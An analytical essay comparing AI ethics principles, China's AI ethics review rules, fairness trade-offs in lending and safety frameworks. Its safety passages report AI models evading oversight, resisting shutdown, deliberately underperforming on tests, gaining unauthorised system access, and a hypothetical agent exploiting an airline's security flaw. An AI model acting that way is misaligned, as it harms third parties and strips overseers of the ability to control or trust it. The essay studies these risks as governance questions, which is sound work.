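The governance principles are closer to the EU guidelines than the Beijing principles are, because a public authority set up the expert group that wrote them and published its advice, as happened in the EU. They are also the better match for the OECD principles, though a looser one. Unlike the OECD's, they do not provide for reviews of progress, and AGORA describes them as "aspirational" even though it lists them as a central government document. The Beijing principles are most like the Asilomar list, since researchers and companies endorsed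 both and no government is responsible for the wording of either.

### From ethical norms to compulsory review

The government has since moved from general principles towards procedures that institutions have to follow. The table shows the main documents on ethics.

| Document | Date | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing principles | May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | None |
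| Governance principles | June 2019 | Government expert committee | None; official guidance |
| Ethical norms | September 2021 | The same committee | None; more detailed guidance |
| Measures for science and technology ethics reviews | September 2023 | Science ministry and nine other bodies | Compulsory review for research with ethical risks |
| Measures for AI ethics reviews | April 2026 | Industry ministry and nine other bodies | Compulsory review; penalties under other laws |
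| National AI law | Not yet adopted | – | – |

The 2021 norms, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, added separate guidance for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. A national standards committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The biggest change for developers came with the April 2026 ethics review measures, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates unofficially.

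The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. If a company wants to build a companion chatbot for lonely people, for example, the project leader must submit a plan to the company's ethics committee describing the algorithms, data sources and intended users, along with an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members must attend the meeting, including experts in AI, ethics and law. They consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy, and they normally have 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it.

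A companion chatbot may also need a further review by outside experts. The list of systems that require one covers those that significantly affect people's emotions, those that can influence public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety or health is at risk. The company must ask the authorities to organise the expert panel, and the committee bases its final decision on the panel's opinion. The committee then checks the project at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for ordinary projects.

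A company's own committee decides on most AI projects, so the system is less strict than the regulation of medicines, to which Geopolitechs compares it. A drug company cannot approve its own drug. The authorities may also waive the outside expert panel for a service that already has to register under China's rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, if those rules include ethical conditions. Many public chatbots could probably qualify for this exception.

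The measures have no penalties of their own. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, written for European standards bodies, says that the authorities must rely on existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research. The system is also still a trial. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, citing risks such as algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

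China still has no comprehensive AI law. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that the country's planning agency promised in July to speed up work on one. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, repeated the promise on 3 November and announced plans for safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also mentioned legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. These are still plans, so the 2026 measures remain the most detailed official account of what the ethical principles require of a developer.

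### Fung and Etienne on direction and limits

*Confucius, cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2022) compares the government committee's eight principles with the EU guidelines. Fung and Etienne argue that the two documents use similar words but express different kinds of ethics. In their reading, the Chinese committee describes the direction AI should take, while the EU experts set limits that developers should not cross.

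Some of their evidence is the wording of the Chinese principle on fairness, which they quote as calling on people to eliminate bias "as much as possible". That sounds more like an aim than a requirement. Other phrases support their reading, such as the statement in the principle on safety that AI systems should "gradually achieve" auditability. A system that nobody can audit yet does not necessarily violate that principle.

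Fung and Etienne explain the difference between Chinese and European AI principles partly through culture. They contrast Confucian ideas about a person's place in a community with the European emphasis on individual rights. They also contrast "Mr. Science", a figure Chinese reformers used about a century ago to express their faith in science, with cyberpunk fiction, which imagines technology as a threat.

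The wording is weaker evidence than it looks. DigiChina's translation of the fairness principle does not contain the phrase "as much as possible", so another translator may have added it. The EU experts also hedged. They wanted developers to remove discriminatory bias when collecting data "where possible", and they had already given up the term "red lines". The Chinese committee wanted to "prohibit abuse and malicious application" of AI. Both texts contain aims and limits, but in different proportions.

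Length may explain much of that difference. The Chinese principles fit on about a page, and the EU guidelines are many times longer. A paragraph that also has to cover data, algorithms and products has little room for precise limits. The Asilomar list, written mostly by Americans and Europeans, has just as few exact limits, so their absence need not be a result of Confucianism.

The cultural explanation must also account for how much Chinese writers read foreign texts. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* found that 28.9% of the authors it examined on WeChat, a messaging and publishing platform, cited sources from both Europe and the United States. Several academic papers posted there interpreted the EU guidelines at length. MERICS thinks parts of the governance principles resemble the EU guidelines closely enough to suggest that Chinese researchers were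 already drawing on European work. Culture may still affect how people understand borrowed ideas, but comparing two documents cannot separate its influence from that of politics or their format.

Fung and Etienne are more convincing when they argue that two sets of principles can use the same word to cover different things. Privacy is their best example. As they acknowledge, the Chinese state keeps full access to personal data, so privacy in the Chinese principles mainly protects people from companies and criminals. A European reader would expect it to protect people from the government too.

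### Privacy, dignity and state surveillance

The strongest criticism of the Chinese documents is that they use words such as privacy and dignity while the state carries out surveillance on an enormous scale. MERICS reported in 2021 that at least a million Muslims were in detention camps in Xinjiang, in western China, where the police used AI alongside conventional methods to repress Uighurs and other minorities. People still decided whom to treat as a terrorist, but AI played a large part in the monitoring.

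MERICS links some of the companies behind the principles to software for tracking minorities. It reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition software that could pick out Uighurs in images and videos. Alibaba belonged to the alliance that endorsed the Beijing principles, under which nobody should use AI to harm human beings. MERICS also names Megvii, which helped found the Beijing academy. A Megvii executive sat on the committee that called for an end to bias and discrimination.

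MERICS argues that China's leaders would not see a contradiction, because they rank national security and stability above privacy and individual rights. In this view, the state can use AI against people the party regards as a threat and still protect everyone else from harmful AI. This explains how officials can sincerely support both, but it does little to answer the critics, because it confirms that the protection does not apply where the state's security interests are at stake.

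A better defence comes from MERICS, which warns against treating all Chinese work on AI ethics as propaganda, since many of the scholars involved want AI to benefit humanity and want to cooperate with colleagues abroad. Chinese citizens also care about AI ethics, and more than 70% of respondents to a 2019 survey were worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. That year a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for requiring face scans at the entrance, and he won. Academics and customers can influence companies, but they have much less power over the police.

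Defenders can also point out that Chinese rules bind companies in ways that Western principles do not. Google could drop its exclusions on its own, but a Chinese developer whose project falls under the 2026 measures cannot abolish its ethics review. The EU's main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. Chinese rules may well be the more immediate obstacle for a company that wants to sell a product with poor privacy protection.

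This is an advantage over voluntary principles, but it is fairer to compare Chinese rules with European law. The AI Act restricts the police as well as companies, with exceptions. By contrast, according to MERICS, China's data protection rules left the government with almost unrestrained power to use personal data for policing. China's privacy law was still a draft when MERICS examined it. The draft covered state bodies, but MERICS expected them to escape its limits by invoking national security or the public interest. MERICS accepts that other countries also use and export surveillance technology, and considers the scale of China's ambitions the main difference.

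The ethics review could in theory cover surveillance. A company that develops facial recognition for the police may have to submit the project to its ethics committee, which must consider discrimination and privacy but also risks to public order. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the draft as requiring reviewers to confirm that a technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Reviewers with that duty would find it hard to reject a system on the grounds that the police intend to use it against the party's opponents.

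## What the five documents say about fairness

Four of the five documents call for AI that is fair or free of unfair bias. The exception, the Asilomar list, has no principle on discrimination. It uses the word "fair" only once, in a research question about making legal systems "more fair and efficient", according to the full text in Principus' *Asilomar Principles* (2017). The list instead calls for sharing AI's benefits with as many people as possible and its economic gains with all of humanity.

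Sharing gains widely and treating people without bias are separate aims. A bank could offer cheap loans to millions of people and still turn down women more often than equally creditworthy men. The clauses on fairness and sharing contain at least four ideas:

- Non-discrimination: nobody fares worse because of race, gender or a similar characteristic.
- Fair shares: society distributes the benefits and costs of AI justly.
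- Inclusion: AI also serves people whom developers tend to overlook, and they have some part in its design.
- Fair procedure: people can find out how an organisation reached a decision and challenge it.

| Document | Non-discrimination | Fair shares | Inclusion | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Freedom from unfair bias, discrimination and stigmatisation | Equal and just distribution of benefits and costs | Access for disabled people; involvement of those affected | Ability to contest a decision |
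| OECD principles | "Non-discrimination and equality" | Less inequality; social justice; benefits "broadly and fairly shared" | Inclusion of underrepresented populations | Under transparency, not fairness |
| Beijing principles | Less discrimination and bias | Shared benefits; equal opportunities for regions and industries | Benefits for neglected or underrepresented people | Only informed consent, as a separate principle |
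| Google, 2018 | No unjust effects, especially those linked to listed characteristics | None | None | Under accountability, not fairness |
| Google, 2025 | "Avoid unfair bias" | Breakthroughs "broadly available" | None | Only general "feedback" |
| Asilomar principles | None by name | Shared benefit and prosperity | Respect for "cultural diversity" | Only for judicial decisions |

The EU experts covered all four ideas and used the firmest verb, writing that AI systems "must" be fair. They acknowledged that people interpret fairness in many ways, then divided it into a substantive part, about outcomes, and a procedural part, about how people can contest those outcomes. In the European Commission's summary, the requirement on fairness is narrower than the principle. It covers unfair bias, accessibility and the involvement of stakeholders, but not the distribution of costs and benefits, so a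 developer who works only from the requirement could easily overlook who bears the costs.

The OECD lists equality, fairness and social justice as separate values without explaining how they differ. It also lists internationally recognised labour rights, which none of the other fairness clauses mentions. An employer that used AI to obstruct a trade union would not satisfy the OECD's principle, even if its use of AI treated workers of every ethnic group alike and so satisfied a rule against discrimination.

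The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence listed "making the system as fair as possible" among the things that ethical design "may include", so a developer could treat fairness as optional. The words "may include" fit the claim that Chinese texts set directions rather than limits, but Google's 2018 promise to "seek to avoid" unjust effects is not much firmer. The academy was more specific about inclusion, asking developers to think especially of people who "would otherwise be easily neglected". Its concern for regions and industries is unusual, since most of the other clauses are about individuals and social groups.

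In 2018 Google named race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief as sensitive characteristics. It admitted that telling fair from unfair bias "is not always simple, and differs across cultures and societies", but did not explain whose view would count when it sold the same product in many countries. Google's 2025 text has neither the list nor the admission. The list had at least given outsiders something to check, such as how a product treated people of different nationalities or incomes.

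### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on 2,000 applications for loans of the same size. Of the 1,000 applicants in group A, 600 would repay, and of the 1,000 in group B, 400 would. Suppose also the AI predicts perfectly who will repay. The bank could approve exactly those people, or it could approve half of each group, starting with those who will repay.

| | Approve everyone who will repay | Approve half of each group |
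|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 600 (60%) | 500 (50%) |
| Approved in B | 400 (40%) | 500 (50%) |
| Good borrowers refused | None | 100, all in A |
| Loans that end in default | None | 100, all in B |

The bank makes 1,000 loans under either policy. The case for the accurate policy is that everyone who would repay gets a loan, whatever their group. Under equal approval, 100 good borrowers miss out only because they belong to A. The 100 extra borrowers in B may not gain much, since a default can leave them with debts and a damaged credit record.

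The case for equal approval starts with why fewer people in B would repay. If employers have underpaid members of B for decades, an accurate lender passes that disadvantage on. Fewer people in B can then buy a home or start a business, which may keep the gap open for the next generation.

### What each document would have the lender do

The EU experts wanted a distribution that is both "equal" and "just", but in this case the two words can support different policies. The AI Act doesn't resolve the ambiguity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that recital 27 describes fairness partly as developing and using AI in a way that "promotes equal access", which could mean an equal chance of approval or the same test for everyone. The experts' 2020 assessment list is more useful to the bank. Its questions cover whether an organisation has considered different definitions of fairness, consulted the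 people affected about the right one and measured the result. The bank would still have to choose a definition, but the list would make it aware of the choice.

The OECD's commitment to non-discrimination favours the accurate policy, because the bank would refuse nobody because of their group, but its aim of reducing economic and social inequalities favours lending more to B. The OECD's Council described the principles as complementary and wanted readers to consider them "as a whole", so neither takes priority.

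The Beijing academy wanted AI to benefit as many people as possible. By that standard, the accurate policy is better, because it gives 1,000 people a loan they can repay, compared with 900 under equal approval. But the sentence that sets this goal also gives special attention to neglected people, and group B may be neglected. The phrase "as fair as possible" doesn't help the bank either, unless the bank already knows what fairness means here and which drawbacks would make a policy count as impossible.

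Google's principles are relevant only if Google supplies the bank's AI. If A and B differ mainly in income, the gap in approvals is linked to a characteristic on the 2018 list. But a lender can hardly ignore income, so the answer depended on whether the effect was "unjust" under the 2018 principles, and since 2025 has depended on whether the bias is "unfair".

The Asilomar principle of shared benefit does not help choose between two policies that produce the same number of loans. A refused applicant might base an argument on the document's general reference to human rights, but that reference does not provide a rule for deciding the case.

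The documents are more useful against cruder discrimination. If the bank refused people in B who had the same prospects as successful applicants in A, it would go against the fairness clauses of the EU, the OECD, Beijing and Google. The refusals would conflict with the Asilomar list only indirectly, through its reference to rights.

### Why the statistical definitions conflict

No real lender predicts defaults perfectly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform. The risk model they built from the data the platform used would rate a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid only about two times in three.

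When predictions are imperfect, researchers usually test fairness by checking whether groups have equal approval rates, equal error rates, or equally reliable predictions. The last property, called calibration, means that the same risk score corresponds to the same chance of default in every group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites proofs that every pair of these definitions conflicts. The conflicts arise because base rates differ between groups, like the 60% and 40% who would repay in the example.

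Suppose the bank's AI now makes mistakes, but 80% of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted, and it refuses 80% of the defaulters in each group. In A, it refuses 320 of the 400 defaulters and 80 of the 600 good borrowers. In B, it refuses 480 of the 600 defaulters and 120 of the 400 good borrowers. A good borrower therefore has a 13% chance of refusal in A and a 30% chance in B. The bank can truthfully tell a regulator that its refusals are equally reliable in both groups, even though a good borrower in B is more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused.

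Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that explains this result. In terms of the loan example, it is:

share of good borrowers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here *p* is the share of the group who would default, *v* is the share of refusals that are correct, and *c* is the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank refuses. Both *v* and *c* are 0.8 in each group. But *p*/(1 − *p*) is about 0.67 in A and 1.5 in B, so the share of good borrowers refused has to differ. The bank can make that share equal only by letting *v* or *c* differ between the groups.

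Chouldechova was studying COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black people and 23% of white people had a high-risk label. Yet a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool whose scores were equally reliable for both groups was bound to produce some imbalance in its errors.

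Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions: calibration, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out to reoffend or default, and equal average scores across groups for those who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to scores from any source, so the bank would face the same trade-off if a loan officer replaced its AI.

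As the first version of the example showed, even perfect prediction does not make equal approval rates compatible with equal error rates. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), only random selection satisfies both when base rates differ. If the bank held a lottery for half of each group, it would approve 300 of the 600 good borrowers in A and 200 of the 400 in B. Its error rates would be equal, but half of its 1,000 loans would end in default. The paper also suggests that society remove the causes of the gap in base rates. This fits the OECD's aim of reducing inequalities, but a bank cannot do it when deciding on current applications.

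### Leaving the choice to law and context

A defender of the documents could reply that principles should not settle such questions, because the right answer depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples. For a screening test that leads to a second examination, equal rates of missed cases across groups may matter most. For a decision to detain someone, it may matter more that people who would not have offended face the same risk of detention in every group. A doctor who applies one threshold to all patients needs a calibrated score.

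There is also a philosophical reason not to prescribe a single measure of fairness. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness, justice and equality as "essentially contested concepts". People may agree on what they mean in the abstract but disagree about how to apply them. If the OECD had prescribed equal approval rates for every use of AI, it would have given hospitals and courts bad advice.

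This is a strong argument against a single formula, but a general document could still specify who should choose the definition and recommend that they publish it with their reasons. The EU guidelines come closest to this with their questions about definitions, although organisations can keep their answers private.

Leaving the choice to law is less satisfactory. The AI Act's rules on biased data do not prescribe a statistical measure. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains that EU discrimination law works case by case. A court may find a system discriminatory even if it passes a fairness test, or allow a practice that disadvantages a group if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. The bank could probably defend its accurate policy as a way to avoid bad loans, but it might not know for certain until someone sued.

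EU non-discrimination law also covers only a closed list of characteristics, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. The EU's anti-discrimination directives do not list income, but Google's 2018 principles do. On this point, Google's voluntary principle was broader than the law.

In the United States, the answer depends partly on the kind of decision. Employment regulators there have a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule's spread into fairness research. B's approval rate under the accurate policy is only 67% of A's, so the same figures in recruitment would raise suspicion. To reach 80% with 1,000 loans, the bank would have to approve about 556 people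 in A and 444 in B. This compromise, which neither side argues for, would refuse about 44 good borrowers instead of 100.

US credit regulation used to prohibit practices with discriminatory effects unless the lender had a legitimate business reason. Coots and colleagues note that creditworthiness was the only such reason courts had accepted. On 22 April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for such effects (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). Two organisations challenged it in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

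The United States adhered to the OECD principles before and after the change. If national law defines "non-discrimination", that commitment's meaning changed for American lenders in July without any decision by the OECD. Principles that defer to law in this way cannot help anyone judge whether the old rule or the new one was fairer.

Even a strict law can rule out one kind of fairness to protect another. US lenders may not use race or gender to assess borrowers, and the platform that Coots and colleagues audited used neither. Their version of the platform's model still overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. The platform's annual return was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests women were paying too much for the risk they posed. Adding race and gender to the model corrected its estimates. Using that model would have raised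 approval rates by about 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by about 3 for Black borrowers, but it would have been illegal.

The audit covered only one platform, which withheld its actual risk scores and had to estimate borrowers' race and gender. But the dilemma does not depend on the exact figures. The lender could ignore gender, or it could use gender to charge equally risky men and women the same price. It could cite the OECD's phrase "non-discrimination and equality" in support of either policy.

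## What the five documents say about safety and human control

All five documents call for safe AI, but "safe" can mean at least three things. Take an AI system that adds chlorine to the water at a treatment plant:

- Reliability and security: the system adds the right dose, even when a sensor breaks or somebody tries to hack it.
- Human oversight: an engineer can see what the system is doing, correct it and switch it off.
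- Protection against catastrophe: nobody can use a very capable AI system to poison the water of many cities, and no such system can escape its developers' control.

A system can be safe in one sense but not in another. A water plant, for example, could run a reliable system that none of its engineers understands well enough to correct. Safety aims can also conflict. A remote off switch protects the public if the system fails, but it also gives a hacker another way to cut off the water.

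| Document | Reliability and security | Human oversight | Protection against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Resilience, accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan | Three forms, depending on the system | Regular reassessment of longer-term concerns |
| OECD principles | Safe in normal use, foreseeable misuse and "other adverse conditions" | "Human agency and oversight"; since 2024, ways to override, repair or retire a system | None by name |
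| Beijing principles | Continuous improvement in robustness and reliability | Continuous improvement in "controllability" | Research on the risks of superintelligence |
| Google, 2018 | Testing, monitoring and best practice from safety research | "Appropriate human direction and control" | None by name |
| Google, 2025 | Testing, monitoring and safeguards | "Appropriate human oversight" | None by name |
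| Asilomar principles | Safe and secure, "verifiably so" where feasible | People choose whether and how to delegate decisions | Five principles on longer-term issues |

### Reliability and fallback plans

The EU experts went into the most detail on reliability. A system needs a fallback plan "in case something goes wrong", according to the European Commission's summary. The experts' two examples were switching from statistical methods to fixed rules and asking a human operator before continuing. At the treatment plant, a system that received impossible sensor readings would return to a standard dose or call an engineer. The plant can test either plan before it relies on the system.

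The OECD says more generally that systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. It therefore accepts that some risk will remain, but doesn't say who decides how much is reasonable. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence asks for "continuous efforts" to improve systems, which a developer could make for years without reaching an acceptable level of safety. The academy also includes the safety of the "external environment" in which a system operates.

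In 2018 Google promised to develop its systems "in accordance with best practices in AI safety research". This was a clever way to make the promise last, because the standard rises as the research improves, but it also makes the standard depend on the quality of that research.

The Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles set the most demanding safety standard of the five documents. They call for AI systems to be verifiably safe where this is "applicable and feasible". Verification requires evidence that other people can check, not just the developer's own confidence. Nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will respond to every possible input, so a developer of such a system could argue that verification is rarely feasible.

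### Three forms of human oversight

The EU experts distinguished three ways for people to oversee an AI system:

- Human-in-the-loop: a person can intervene in every decision. An engineer approves each change to the chlorine dose.
- Human-on-the-loop: people can intervene while they design the system, and they monitor it in operation. Engineers set the highest and lowest permitted doses, then watch the readings.
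- Human-in-command: people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. The water company might switch to manual dosing during a flood, or decide against using AI at all.

The experts accepted that a human in the loop is often impossible or undesirable. A bank has only a fraction of a second to check each card payment for fraud. Even where there is time, an engineer who has to approve hundreds of small changes in a shift will probably stop reading them. The experts therefore added that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This is one of the most useful rules in the five documents because developers can apply it when close supervision is not practical.

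The OECD said little on this subject until 2024, when it added that people should be able to have harmful or misbehaving systems "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely". The word "safely" matters because switching off the AI at a treatment plant with no manual backup could be as dangerous as leaving it on. The clause also covers "undesired behaviour", so an operator doesn't have to wait for harm before acting. But the OECD did not specify who should have the power to override a system, and it called for these safeguards only "as appropriate".

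The Beijing academy listed controllability among the technical qualities that developers should improve, without explaining who should be in control. Under the Asilomar principle on human control, people should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI, which is close to the EU's human-in-command approach. Apart from a principle on self-improving systems, the Asilomar list has nothing specific about taking back control after delegating a decision.

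Google weakened its wording in 2025, when it replaced its 2018 promise of "human direction and control" with "human oversight". The earlier phrase meant that people would decide what a system does. The change is small if oversight includes the power to stop a system. But Google does not define the term in its principles, and a company could claim to oversee a system by reading its logs after it has acted.

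### Catastrophic risk and superintelligence

Only the Asilomar Principles devote a section to catastrophe. Just three of the 23 principles use the word "must", including those on catastrophic risks and self-improving systems.

Asilomar's principle on risks requires efforts to mitigate catastrophic risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact", meaning the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify an enormous effort. But nobody can measure the probability, and someone who puts it at 1 in 10 billion gets less than one expected death and can ignore the problem. The principle against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI helps a little, because it rules out the easiest reason for choosing such a tiny number, that AI will never become capable enough.

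Another principle calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to very rapid growth. The words "designed to" leave a gap. A company might design a model to write ordinary software and then use it to build the next model, which would be better at building the one after that. No system in the series would be designed to improve itself, but the result could be much the same.

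The Beijing academy encouraged research into the risks of superintelligence and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial, but it did not ask for control measures. The EU experts were more doubtful, writing that AI was still limited to particular domains and needed skilled people to specify its goals. Their passage on longer-term concerns was short and mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote. They still recommended regular reassessment because the possible harm was large and the future uncertain.

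Metzinger, who had worked on the red lines, complained in a commentary reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the guidelines ignored long-term risks. "Ignored" is too strong, but he was right to want more attention to them. The experts' advice to keep reassessing the risks is less dated than their description of AI as limited to particular domains, since companies now sell general-purpose models that write software, analyse images and carry out long tasks.

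The OECD's preamble acknowledges that the effects of future AI "may be hard to foresee", but its principles do not mention superintelligence or catastrophic risk. Google's 2018 post ends with a section called "AI for the long term", but the section is about working with others and sharing lessons. One could defend both documents as written about the AI of their time, though this is less convincing for Google because it already owned DeepMind, whose co-founder Demis Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles.

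### Google's frontier safety framework

Google has since dealt with catastrophic risk in a separate document, Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework. It sets out a procedure for detecting when the company's most advanced models become dangerous and deciding what to do about it. Google DeepMind uses the framework "alongside" the AI principles and published the second version on 4 February 2025, the day Google rewrote those principles.

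Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is built around "critical capability levels", which the company sets by working out how a model could cause severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need. The levels cover weapons, including biological and nuclear ones, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research itself. The company tests a new model before its first external release. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model may improve before the next test. If a model reaches the critical level, staff must write a "safety case", an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal body has to agree before Google releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work.

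The closest successor to Google's 2018 promise of human control is a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) drew attention to this kind of danger in the previous version of Google's document. The OECD's clause on overriding systems assumes that an engineer who tries to switch a system off will succeed, which may not be true of such a model.

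Google puts this threshold in a lower category, for harm that is "significant" rather than severe. Models in this category need regular risk assessments but no safety case. Google reserves the stricter process for models that greatly accelerate AI research or can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. These levels provide much of what the Asilomar participants wanted for self-improving systems. They also cover models that the words "designed to" leave out, because Google looks at what a model can do or has done, whatever its developers intended.

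Google's framework carries out parts of the Asilomar list that Google left out of its own principles. It is much more useful to an engineer than either text, but Google still makes the important judgments itself. When Google assesses misuse, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. The Asilomar principles call on developers to cooperate to avoid this kind of corner-cutting. Google writes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

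There is some evidence that Google will restrict a model. In September 2026 it withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The next month it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers external testing, monitoring after launch and a "trusted access" programme.

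### Other companies, the EU code and China's frameworks

Many of Google's competitors have similar frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares those of 12 companies. All 12 cover accountability and how the company will update its policy, but only eight include conditions for halting development. Those eight still go further than the Asilomar list, which includes no such conditions.

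The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, makes such frameworks part of how companies can show they comply with the AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories that develop the most capable models must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The OECD wants people to be able to override, repair or retire a system, which are nearly the same three abilities. The 2019 experts advised reassessing longer-term concerns, and the code makes this a regular part of developers' work.

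China's national standards committee added the prevention of loss of control to the principles of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025. The same year, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework for frontier models, with thresholds that a model should never cross and lower ones that serve as warnings. Both frameworks are voluntary. They make the Beijing academy's idea of "controllability" more specific and continue the research the academy wanted on very advanced AI. Company ethics committees must also consider controllability under the compulsory reviews of 2026. The government's expert committee also called for controllable AI in June 2019, so these developments cannot be credited to the academy alone.

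The 2017 Asilomar principle on self-improvement calls for strict controls but doesn't specify any. The issue has since become a practical one for companies. In June 2026 Anthropic warned of the risks of AI that improves itself and urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026). The institute welcomed the warning, and by September it wanted companies to limit the use of self-improvement immediately.

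### Agents, hidden behaviour and copied models

The five documents are much less useful for AI agents that act on other people's systems. Suppose a customer asks an agent to get a refund from an airline, and the agent logs in to the airline's website, finds a security flaw and uses it to approve the refund itself. The customer, who can stop the agent, has no reason to. The airline does, but it can only block the agent's access, if it notices in time.

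On its policy page, Google describes its agents as secure and "with users in control", and the customer in this example is in control. That is part of the problem. The clauses on oversight mostly assume that the people who supervise a system also want to prevent the harm it might do. The OECD's clause covers "undesired behaviour", but the customer wanted the refund. The EU experts did consider that other AI agents might interfere with a system, but as a threat to its robustness. The Beijing academy's reference to the external environment comes closest to protecting the airline, though it gives no rule about when an agent needs permission. (Who should pay for the damage is a question of accountability.)

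In September 2026, 22 political leaders warned that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. The signatories include the president of the European Commission but nobody from the United States or China. They wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", which combines Google's wording from 2018 and 2025. They did not specify whether the human in control should be the customer, the airline or the developer.

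Testing has become harder too. Google's 2018 promise to test AI in "constrained environments" works well if a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility and on whether the model deliberately underperformed, neither of which the 2018 principles covered.

A developer also cannot always retire a model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer cannot decommission those copies. Google's framework has security levels to prevent theft of the weights, but it also allows the company to publish them if the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Once the weights are published, the OECD's clause can work only if everyone who runs a copy is willing and able to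 switch it off.

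## What the five documents say about accountability

If an AI agent exploits a security flaw to get its user a refund, the airline will want somebody to answer for it. The user may not have known about the flaw, the developer never asked for the refund, and nobody can sue the agent itself. A principle of accountability helps the airline only if it settles four questions:

- Who must answer: the user, the developer or both?
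- To whom: the airline, a regulator, a court or the public?
- For what: the lost money, the way the developer trained the agent, or the failure to notice what it was doing?
- What follows if they fail: compensation, a fine or nothing?

| Document | Who must answer | To whom | For what | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Those who develop, deploy or use AI | Auditors; people harmed | AI systems and their outcomes | Redress for people harmed; no penalty |
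| OECD principles | "AI actors", according to their roles | People harmed; whoever makes an "inquiry" | Proper functioning and respect for the other principles | Not stated |
| Beijing principles | Researchers and developers; users in part | Not stated | Ethical, legal and social risks of their products | Users can withdraw data or leave the service |
| Google, 2018 | Google | "People" | Its AI systems | Appeal; no penalty |
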